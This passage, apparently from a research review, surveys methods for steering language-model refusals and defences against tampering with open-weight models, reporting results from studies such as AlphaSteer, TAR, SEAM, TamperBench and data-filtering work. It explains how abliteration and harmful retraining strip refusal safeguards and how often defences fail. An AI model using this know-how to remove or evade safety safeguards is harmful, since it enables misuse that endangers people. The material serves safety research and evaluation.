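This means the edit adds nothing to any of those activations. Every row of Δ lies in the null space of H_b, the set of directions in which no harmless activation has any component. To satisfy the constraint, they write Δ = Δ̃P. The matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so PH_b = 0 and the constraint holds whatever Δ̃ is. They then fit Δ̃ by least squares, so that the edit comes as close as possible to adding the refusal direction when the prompt is harmful.

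The same construction can make emails more formal without changing text messages. Suppose two text messages have the activations (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a typical email has (5, 1). Both messages lie along the diagonal, so the null space is the direction perpendicular to it, (1, −1). P turns both messages into (0, 0) and the email into (2, −2). If the desired change for emails is (0, 2), Δ̃ only has to turn (2, −2) into (0, 2). Multiplying the two matrices gives

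Δh = (0, 0.5 × (h₁ − h₂))

where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the activation. With λ = 1, the email moves to (5, 3) and the messages stay where they were. A new message slightly off the diagonal, at (3.2, 2.8), moves by only 0.2. But a poem at (6, 2) moves by the full (0, 2), although nobody asked for formal poems, because the examples of texts to leave alone contained no poems.

In a real model, harmless activations vary at least a little in almost every direction, so there may be no useful null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none. This is why harmless prompts pass through almost, but not completely, unchanged.

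They tested the method on seven kinds of jailbreak, built from 100 harmful questions. The table compares the method with adding the same refusal direction to every prompt. The score for ordinary use averages four tests, which cover following instructions, answering harmless questions that look dangerous, and mathematics at two levels.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: unedited | Plain steering | AlphaSteer | Ordinary use: unedited | Plain steering | AlphaSteer |
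|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 100% | 92% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer lost at most eight points of protection and kept nearly all of each model's usefulness. It was weakest against a jailbreak that hides the request in a cipher, where Llama resisted only 63% of attempts. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on reasoning models or larger models.

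### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The example of the poem suggests looking for hidden damage among harmless prompts unlike those used to build the edit. Canesse and colleagues tested prompts of this kind. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered. For each request, they had another language model write 19 variants with the same harmful intent, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that resembled it. Half of the harmless prompts kept the request's structure, and the other half reused its alarming words.

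| Model | Harmful refused: unedited | Plain steering | AlphaSteer | Harmless answered: unedited | Plain steering | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% | 96% | 93% | 99% | 67% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 90% | 73% | 99% | 63% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18% | 87% | 66% | 99% | 28% | 95% |

On average, plain steering reduced the share of harmless requests that models answered by 47 points, while AlphaSteer, the more precise method, reduced it by 9. Models with AlphaSteer also refused about 10 points fewer harmful requests than those with plain steering. So precision helps defenders, but AlphaSteer looks less impressive here than in its original tests. In Sheng and colleagues' test with innocent questions that look dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% before the edit and 91% after. In the new test, the same model's answer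 rate fell from 97% to 74%.

Most of that loss came from prompts that kept the structure of a harmful request, not from those that reused its words. This fits the idea that the constraint protects only the kinds of text in the harmless examples, though Canesse and colleagues did not test this. AlphaSteer also lowered general knowledge scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points. Canesse and colleagues tuned each method on separate validation data, but the methods are sensitive to their settings, so tuning may explain some of the gap between the studies.

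General tests can miss a method's side effects. On Llama, CAST lowered the general knowledge score by less than 0.1 points, but the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model answered fell by 26 points. Conversely, Goyal and Daumé found that edits that reduce over-refusal also lowered resistance to jailbreaks, even though results on ordinary tests looked fine.

### Better refusals, and refusals of images

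A correct refusal can still be unhelpful, so Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER, published in August 2026, to refuse a harmful request and then suggest something safe. It averages the activation's alignment with the refusal direction over the whole network and acts only if the average is positive. On Llama-3.1-8B, it acted on 77% of harmful prompts, and 96% of the prompts it acted on were harmful.

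ALTSTEER then changes the strength of two vectors as the model writes. One pushes towards refusal and the other towards explanation and alternatives. At token *i* of a maximum of *T*, their strengths are

refusal: a(1 − √(i/T)), alternatives: b(1 + √(i/T))

where *a* and *b* are the starting strengths. The same schedule could produce a letter that opens formally and becomes warmer. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, √0.25 = 0.5, so the push towards formality would be half its original strength and the push towards warmth one and a half times its own.

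On four sets of harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative from 22% to 61%. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, including on the mathematics tests where CAST had failed. But among replies that offered an alternative, the share with unsafe content rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because many more replies offered an alternative, unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% of all replies to about 13%, a serious drawback of making refusals friendlier this way. Qwen2.5-7B already suggested safe alternatives in 84% of replies, and ALTSTEER brought no overall improvement on that model.

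More precise editing has also let developers extend refusals to images. Models that read images often inherit their safety training from a text model, partly because unsafe training images are difficult to collect. In June 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* introduced MARS, which uses a refusal direction found with text alone to strengthen refusals of images and video. The method first subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured images to correct for the offset that images share. It then steers the model only if the corrected activation still points towards refusal.

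Molmo2 refused 99% of safe images without the correction and 7% with it. Across five models, refusals of unsafe images rose by 25 to 68 percentage points. The best result was on Qwen3-VL, where refusals of unsafe images rose from 14% to 79% and refusals of safe images rose from 0.1% to 2.2%. The same model's refusals of requests that used a video as a jailbreak rose from 29% to 88%.

The results were worse for other models. After the edit, InternVL 3.5 refused 10% of safe images and still refused only 12% of the video jailbreaks. Qwen3.5's score on a test of reasoning about images fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. Refusal directions evidently carry over from text to images, but a developer would need to check each model separately.

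### Who controls the edit

These methods can be used to weaken safeguards or to protect them. Lee and colleagues show that CAST can suppress refusals in a chosen category as well as induce them. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that someone could adapt AlphaSteer to assist jailbreaks. In the SteeringSafety tests described earlier, conditional steering made refusal suppression more precise.

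When only the provider can edit a model's activations, better steering improves the provider's defences without giving users a new way to remove refusals, unless one of the provider's own edits accidentally weakens them. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes withholding the weights as the only widely deployed way to keep a model easy for its provider to steer but harder for anyone else. A provider that withholds the weights can also monitor for misuse and update its protections. Users can still write jailbreaks, but AlphaSteer is designed to resist them.

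CAST, AlphaSteer, ALTSTEER and MARS all work while the model runs, so once the weights are public, they protect the model only if the person running it includes them. Someone who wants harmful answers can leave them out instead of having to defeat them. AlphaSteer's 92% to 98% resistance to jailbreaks then no longer matters. The relevant figures are those for deliberate removal of safeguards, which were high even with a single vector.

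Other protections around a model have the same weakness. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that separate models that screen inputs and outputs are useful in a running service but can't stop people from changing the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that developers can't apply access rules to a model that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

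Many people who use an open-weight model never handle its weights. If a company downloads the model and offers it as a service, its customers can only send text, and the company can protect the model with AlphaSteer just as the developer of a closed model could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Precise steering can therefore reduce casual misuse of open-weight models and protect the customers of responsible companies, but it barely hinders a determined attacker who has a copy of the model.

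### Protection built into the weights

A defence is more likely to survive release if it is part of the weights. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, turned selective refusal into a permanent edit to the weights. Their method estimates which part of a network matters most for refusing a category of request, then changes only that part, typically less than 5% of the weights. The result is an ordinary model file, so anyone who downloads it gets the protection without installing anything else.

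On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit for requests about crime raised refusals of harmful prompts from 42% to 84% and of harmless ones from 1.2% to 2.6%. A similar edit not confined to the selected part refused 86% of harmful prompts but also 15% of harmless ones, so most of the benefit came from choosing where to edit. Refusals on a separate set of jailbreaks rose from 32% to 84%, and general knowledge and mathematics scores changed by about one point. The method did less well on requests for medical and legal advice, where Llama refused 51% and 43% of the prompts it was meant to refuse.

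These results show that a precise defensive edit can be distributed as part of a model's weights. Kasliwal and colleagues left the study of attacks that use access to the edited weights to later work, so the results don't show whether the edit can withstand tampering. It may not, since the ordinary refusals that Arditi and colleagues switched off were also part of the weights. Some researchers train safeguards specifically to survive tampering, which is a harder goal than making refusals selective.

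If a third party adds protection to a model that is already public, an attacker can download the original instead. Only the developer can build the protection into the first release, but the developer can't recall that version if the protection turns out to be flawed.

The defensive gains therefore differ in how well they survive release:

| Protection | On a provider's servers | Released, cooperative user | Released, hostile user |
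|---|---|---|---|
| Steering while the model runs | Works | Works if the user includes it | User can leave it out |
| Filters and monitoring | Work | Work if the user installs them | User can leave them out |
| Later corrections | Provider applies them | User must download them | User can keep the old version |
| Refusals strengthened in the weights | Work | Work automatically | Not tested for C-ΔΘ |

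Knowing how to edit a model without harming it also remains useful to cooperative users. A company that customises an open-weight model can use a safety constraint such as STEER-BIND to avoid weakening refusals by accident, and can test its edits on both jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

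## Do tamper-resistance defences hold on open weights?

Tamper resistance is the ability of a safeguard to survive changes to a model's weights or activations. So far, no defence meant to make refusals harder to remove has held up well in independent tests on open weights. Some lower the attacker's success rate, but they often also weaken the model's ordinary abilities. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but only against harms that depend on that knowledge.

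Researchers designed most of these defences to resist fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further on harmful examples. Removing a refusal direction requires no training. A defence can therefore withstand one attack and fail against the other, and until 2026 few researchers had tested defences against both.

### Simulating retraining in advance

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, measures how safe the result is, and adjusts the original weights to make it safer. With θ for the weights, it minimises

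λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the model stays safe after an attack. L_retain is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to their starting values. The two λs set the balance between these goals.

TAR could also keep a model formal even if somebody later retrains it on casual text. Suppose version A has a formality loss of 0.8 after simulated retraining and a loss of 0.1 on ordinary writing, while version B has losses of 0.4 and 0.3. If both λs are 1, the totals are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, so B is better under TAR's objective although it writes worse. If λ_retain is 3 instead, the totals are 1.1 and 1.3, so A is better.

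The choice of L_TR mattered. An earlier approach aimed to maximise the attacker's error, but models learned to make it very large for only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. To suppress dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximised the attacked model's uncertainty about the relevant text, which eventually held the simulated attacker back throughout the attack. To protect refusals, they used a loss that rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

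TAR suppressed knowledge well in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After up to 26 kinds of retraining, the model correctly answered an average of 35% of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 27% on chemical security and 29% on cybersecurity. The undefended model scored 71%, 48% and 46%, and guessing would give 25%. TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

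The results for refusals were much weaker, even in the original paper. After retraining, the attack success rate averaged 64% with TAR and 73% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection varied when the retraining differed from the kinds they had simulated.

### Making harmful retraining backfire

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, lets harmful retraining go ahead but makes it ruin the model. It relies on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g_a* be the gradient for harmful examples and *g_b* the gradient for ordinary ones. SEAM minimises

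L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + αL_up(θ) + βL_sd(θ), where L_sd(θ) = cos(g_a, g_b)

The unlearning term, L_ul, is low when the model predicts harmful answers poorly, so an attacker has to retrain it for longer. The utility term, L_up, is low when the model predicts refusals of harmful requests well, which also turned out to preserve its general abilities. The self-destructive term, L_sd, is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

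A retraining step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a. The error on ordinary tasks then changes by about

−η(g_a · g_b)

Suppose someone wants a model to break if anyone retrains it to write casually. The gradient of the model's error is (3, 4) on casual text and (−4, −3) on summarising articles. Their dot product is −24 and their cosine similarity is −0.96, so a gradient descent step on casual text with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the summarising error by about 0.24. If the summarising gradient were (4, 3) instead, the same step would lower that error by about 0.24.

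SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score rose above 10% while its general score stayed above 30%. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions. In a further test on kinds of harm not covered in SEAM's training, the strongest retraining left a harmfulness score of 0% but cut the general score to 27%, close to guessing on some tests. The mildest retraining left a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, which narrowly counts as a success.

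TAR and SEAM are both designed for attackers who update the weights using gradients. Projecting out a refusal direction doesn't involve gradient updates, so it doesn't trigger SEAM's trap and isn't among the attacks that TAR simulates.

### Disrupting activations and rehearsing the loss of refusal

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance* that circuit-breaker training leaves a model's activations for harmless text unchanged and turns those for harmful text perpendicular to their original direction. If the training targeted formal text instead, an activation of (4, 3) might become (−3, 4). The new activation has no component along the original direction, so later layers that relied on that component no longer receive the information they need to continue in a formal style.

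Circuit breakers resist many jailbreaks, but they did badly in Tamirisa and colleagues' retraining tests. After retraining, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 85% with circuit breakers and 73% without them.

ReFAT, from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), targets representation edits more directly. It simulates the loss of the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to respond safely without it. When the researchers later removed the direction from a Llama model trained this way, the model began its replies agreeably but then politely declined or explained why the request was harmful. Some automatically generated jailbreaks still worked. The paper notes that these prompts differed greatly from the ordinary instructions used to find the refusal direction, and recommends finding it with more varied ones.

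### TamperBench

These defences are hard to compare using their original papers because each group chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presented at the KDD conference in August, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence, including TAR, circuit breakers and ReFAT. Two of the kinds of tampering were retraining on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards by accident.

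For each model and type of tampering, the researchers searched for the version that made the model most harmful without lowering its general knowledge score by more than 10%. They scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully it complied with the request and how specific and convincing it was. Every model, including those with tamper-resistance defences, had a worst-case score above 0.74.

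The 10% cap excludes attacks that succeed only by badly damaging the model. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on general knowledge, down from 59%. Such a model may agree to every request but be of little use to an attacker.

TAR had some effect in this test, lowering the worst-case score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since the cap is relative to each model's starting score, the tampered TAR model was also far less capable than the others.

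Larger model size offered no obvious protection against harmful retraining. In preliminary tests, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 after retraining and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

### Why the original tests looked better

One reason defences looked stronger in their developers' own tests is that the attacks were weaker. Hossain and colleagues showed this by tuning two defences against much milder retraining, in which most of the data was harmless. A defence called Booster then reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and a version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against full-strength retraining, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

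The number of attacks also matters. Suppose a defence is meant to keep a model formal, and each way of retraining it on casual text has an independent 10% chance of overcoming the defence. With three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

With 20 attempts, it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

An attacker can make several attempts and keep the best result, even though real attempts aren't independent. Defenders who try only a few fixed attacks will usually underestimate that result. Casper and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their review of open-weight safety. Papers introducing a defence often reported that it resisted thousands of steps of retraining, but in independent tests the best defences resisted only several hundred.

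Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut general knowledge scores on the Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet much of the harmfulness returned after an attack. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Recommended settings may not suit every model, and some versions in the tuning experiment lost less general knowledge, but none stopped full-strength retraining.

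TamperBench provides little evidence about representation editing, though. Eight of its nine kinds of tampering retrain the model. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while the model runs but doesn't remove a refusal direction. It had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Changes that need no retraining

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, filled part of this gap in May 2026. They tested TAR and SEAM against removal of the refusal direction, a simple jailbreak, and the two together. The researchers report attack success rates of 16% to 96% against the defended models. Removing the direction was usually much more effective than the jailbreak, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it gave these results:

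| Set of harmful requests | No added defence: before, after | SEAM: before, after | TAR: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, 85% | 2%, 73% | 5%, 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, 97% | 0%, 96% | 4%, 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, 97% | 1%, 93% | 29%, 33% |

TAR generally resisted the edit better than SEAM, which made little difference on two of the three sets. TAR's small rise on HarmBench is only partly reassuring, because the model already answered 29% of those requests before the edit. Another table in the paper gives 77% instead of 33% for what appears to be the same test.

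These are also worst-case figures, because Kuo and colleagues tried many versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. When they chose a single version in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR on BeaverTails, and 8% for SEAM and 40% for TAR on HarmBench. Which defence holds up better therefore depends on the requests and on how many attempts the attacker makes.

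TAR's advantage may not be stable either. In a later experiment with the same model and BeaverTails requests but a different setup, the edit succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. It succeeded 87% of the time against RepNoise and 79% against Vaccine, two other defences against retraining. Retraining attacks in the same experiment succeeded 77% of the time against the undefended model, 73% against SEAM and 50% against TAR, so SEAM gave little protection even against the kind of attack it was designed to resist.

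TAR also harmed ordinary use more than any other defence. General knowledge accuracy fell from 68% to 63% with SEAM and to 47% with TAR. If guessing gives 25%, TAR removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Both defences raised false refusals of everyday instructions from 0.1% to about 2.5%. On a model with 1 billion parameters, TAR raised them from 0.5% to 5.4%. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model being less able to answer anything well. By contrast, an attacker who removed the refusal direction changed the general knowledge scores of all three models by no more than 1.5 points.

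Kuo and colleagues then proposed a defence of their own, abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing a refusal direction from a model's weights.) Like ReFAT, it simulates the loss of the refusal direction during training. They tested it alone and on top of the other defences, using BeaverTails requests. The table shows attack success after removal of the direction:

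| Model and starting point | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, no other defence | 93% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-1B, SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-1B, TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no other defence | 99% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAR | 83% | 67% |

The paper's summary reports a reduction of 10% to 20%, which roughly fits the cases where ART is added to SEAM or TAR. Without another defence, ART gave reductions of 44 and 34 points. On its own, it did nothing to stop retraining, and on Gemma it raised false refusals from 0% to 11%. TAR and ART together gave the best overall protection on Llama, but attacks still succeeded 43% of the time with retraining and 67% of the time with the edit.

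### Defences aimed at representation edits

Other researchers have tried to make the refusal direction harder to find. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) replaces the activations that signal refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the parts of the network that use them. On a scale where higher scores mean more refusal, abliteration, which removes the refusal direction, lowered Gemma's score to −16.0 without this defence and to −1.3 with it. The defence helped a lot, but abliteration still partly worked. Another defence, AlphaSteer, kept the score slightly above zero, but it weakened refusals even before any attack, and it protects a model only while the operator keeps AlphaSteer running.

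In another approach, the defender plants a decoy signal so that an attacker removes the decoy instead of the refusal direction. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), attack success returned to 65% once the attacker adapted to the decoy. *Fool's Gold* itself assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals, and tries to change what the model then writes.

The broadest comparison dates from November 2026. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, report that earlier studies tested each defence of this kind against at most one type of refusal-removing edit. Their own method tries to weaken the signal from which an attacker estimates the direction. For two groups of texts, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂² along the direction, it reduces

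d = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose formal texts average 7 along a formality direction and casual texts average 3, and each group has a variance of 1. Then *d* is 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 5.5 and 4.5 without changing the variances, *d* falls to 0.5. The averages now differ by only 1, so an estimate from a limited number of examples is much noisier.

On its own, this objective could also erase the model's ability to tell the two groups apart. INSEP therefore includes terms that preserve the original model's refusals and ordinary answers, so that refusal has to rely on something other than the direction an attacker would remove.

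Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, including circuit breakers, ReFAT and ART, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the defences against a jailbreak and four refusal-removing edits, some of them from 2025 and 2026. INSEP had the best average on a combined score covering harm, coherence, directness, false refusals and general knowledge. Combining these measures is sensible because an incoherent model could score well on harm alone. But ranking first among seven defences doesn't show that INSEP makes a model safe to release, and its developers ran the comparison themselves.

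At least some defences have therefore faced improved edits. Coverage is still uneven:

| Defence | Retraining | Removal of one refusal direction | Newer refusal-removing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| SEAM | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Circuit breakers | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| ReFAT | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| ART | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| INSEP | Not tested | Tested | Tested |

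The table covers only the studies discussed here. Its last column matters because a defence that holds against today's standard edit may fail against a better one. Removing a single direction left circuit breakers intact, but Brugere and colleagues describe a 2026 method that uses several directions and defeats them.

However, the newer edits in these tests came from research on removing refusals. The tests didn't include Azizi and colleagues' cleaned vectors or Abdullaev and colleagues' input-dependent steering, which also improved ordinary steering. These studies therefore didn't test whether better benign steering makes a defended model easier to attack.

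### Varying how a model learns to refuse

Ordinary refusal training may also affect how easily someone can remove a model's refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that refusal depends so heavily on one direction partly because training examples tend to start with the same few words. These repeated openings push the activations in similar ways, so varying them should spread the effect over more directions.

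Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to a set of vectors. For the opening words in the training examples, it has a simple form. If *f* is the share of examples that begin with the most common opening, then

stable rank = 1 / f

If every formal email in a training set begins with "Dear", the stable rank is 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4. But if there are 16 openings and half the emails begin with "Dear", it is only 2, so adding rare alternatives to a dominant phrase does little to raise the stable rank.

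To test the idea, Labunets trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. Among versions that refused about 60% of the time, those trained with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing one direction weakened their refusals less. This looks like an easy improvement, and it fits the earlier evidence that the first few words of a reply matter a great deal. But the study covers one small model and didn't test removing several directions, which is the obvious attack on a defence that spreads refusal across more of them. Labunets considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence.

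*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first trains the model to imitate example answers, the second adds written reasoning to the examples, and the third trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. On one set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, attacks on Gemma succeeded 31% of the time after imitation training, 8% after reasoning training and 0% after preference training. But Gemma with preference training also refused 32% of harmless questions that look dangerous, compared with 36% after imitation training and 1% after reasoning training.

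Nguyen and colleagues looked for three properties: refusal shouldn't depend on a few components, strengthening it shouldn't damage other abilities, and developers should be able to correct it with small edits. No training method achieved all three. On Llama, for example, steering strongly towards refusal reduced general knowledge accuracy from around 30% to 4% or less with every method, whereas Gemma's accuracy stayed stable.

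This experiment tested jailbreaks and steering towards refusal, not deliberate removal of safeguards, so it is only indirect evidence about tamper resistance. Its third property also conflicts with tamper resistance on open weights, because if a developer can easily correct a model's refusals with a small edit, an attacker may be able to remove them in a similar way.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

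All the defences above try to preserve refusals or suppress abilities the model already has. Data filtering instead removes documents on dangerous subjects before training begins. Editing can make a model willing to answer, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. More precise editing should therefore give an attacker little advantage against this defence.

*Deep Ignorance* provides the strongest evidence that filtering training data works. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They filtered with a list of suspicious terms and, in some versions, a classifier that checked the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens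 of relevant text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped prevent this, so the two defences complement each other. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied information. Filtering also does not prevent harms that need no specialist knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

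More selective filtering could reduce the amount of useful text lost. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, based on models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Much more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. The paper recommends combining filtering with other safeguards and finds that refusal training can add to the protection filtering provides.

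The latest evidence suggests that active suppression can strengthen data filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, November 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data, then interrupted ordinary training at intervals with steps that made the model worse at predicting a sample of those documents. They measured resistance by how many tokens of medical text were needed to retrain each model to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

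| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. It hardly affected the largest model's predictions of general text, but that model did somewhat worse on biology, the subject closest to medicine, than it did with document filtering alone. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest retraining runs.

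The resistance is still low in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on roughly 20.6 billion tokens (about 20 per parameter), so 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the original training. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* is much higher, at 300 million tokens, but it comes from a different test. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether models could answer expert questions about biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well they predicted medical articles. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of such articles long before it learns the facts in them. The subjects and model sizes also differ, and nobody has yet shown that suppression during training works on dangerous knowledge or in a model large enough to be useful to an attacker.

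## How much does better precision add to the risk from open weights?

Better precision probably adds little to the risk from today's open-weight models, because people can already remove most refusals with few resources and little visible damage to the model. It could add more if developers start releasing models with working defences, or if the side effects of current methods make models worse at long, complicated tasks. Nobody has measured either possibility directly.

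This section concerns marginal risk, the risk that a method adds beyond what is already available. The baseline is high. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, an undefended model answered most harmful requests after the standard edit and lost almost none of its general knowledge. Newer and stronger models seem no harder to alter. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a September test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, complied with every harmful request in one set after researchers removed its safeguards. A better method can't raise that compliance rate, so it can only keep more of the model's capability, succeed against models with defences, or require less skill and effort.

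Some misuse doesn't require removing safeguards, so a more precise way to remove refusals adds nothing to the risk from it. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it refused none of 10 tasks that asked it, without openly malicious wording, to develop software exploits as an agent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also never refused the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI.

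### More capability kept

General knowledge tests suggest that safeguard removal leaves a model's abilities almost intact, but they could miss changes in judgement. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in July 2026 with a task that has nothing to do with refusal. Models had to predict whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, given the same analysts' briefs and the same transcript of a debate. The study covered 18 weeks and two pairs of models, each made up of an original and a version with its refusals removed. Every model made each prediction five times, for a total of

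60 × 18 × 5 × 4 = 21,600 decisions

The original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so any difference between an original model and its modified version is a side effect of the modification rather than an opinion that refusals had hidden.

| Change after safeguard removal | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
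| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Share of answers in valid format | 100% in both versions | 100% in both versions |

The shift towards optimism is the most secure finding, since Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. The 95% intervals are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. A rising market can't explain the shift, because both versions received the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The results on confidence and wording are more tentative. Fafuła settled the list of uncertainty words only after the run, and a planned test for a drop in very low confidence scores found almost no such scores in any version.

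Ordinary checks would have missed most of this. The two Qwen versions followed the instructions equally well, and the edited Gemma was only slightly worse, for instance in naming a concrete price that would change its mind (85% of answers, down from 95%). A test of accuracy could miss the shift too. Let *p* be the share of the time that a model predicts a rise and *q* the share of the time that stocks do rise. If the model has no skill, so that its predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, then

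accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

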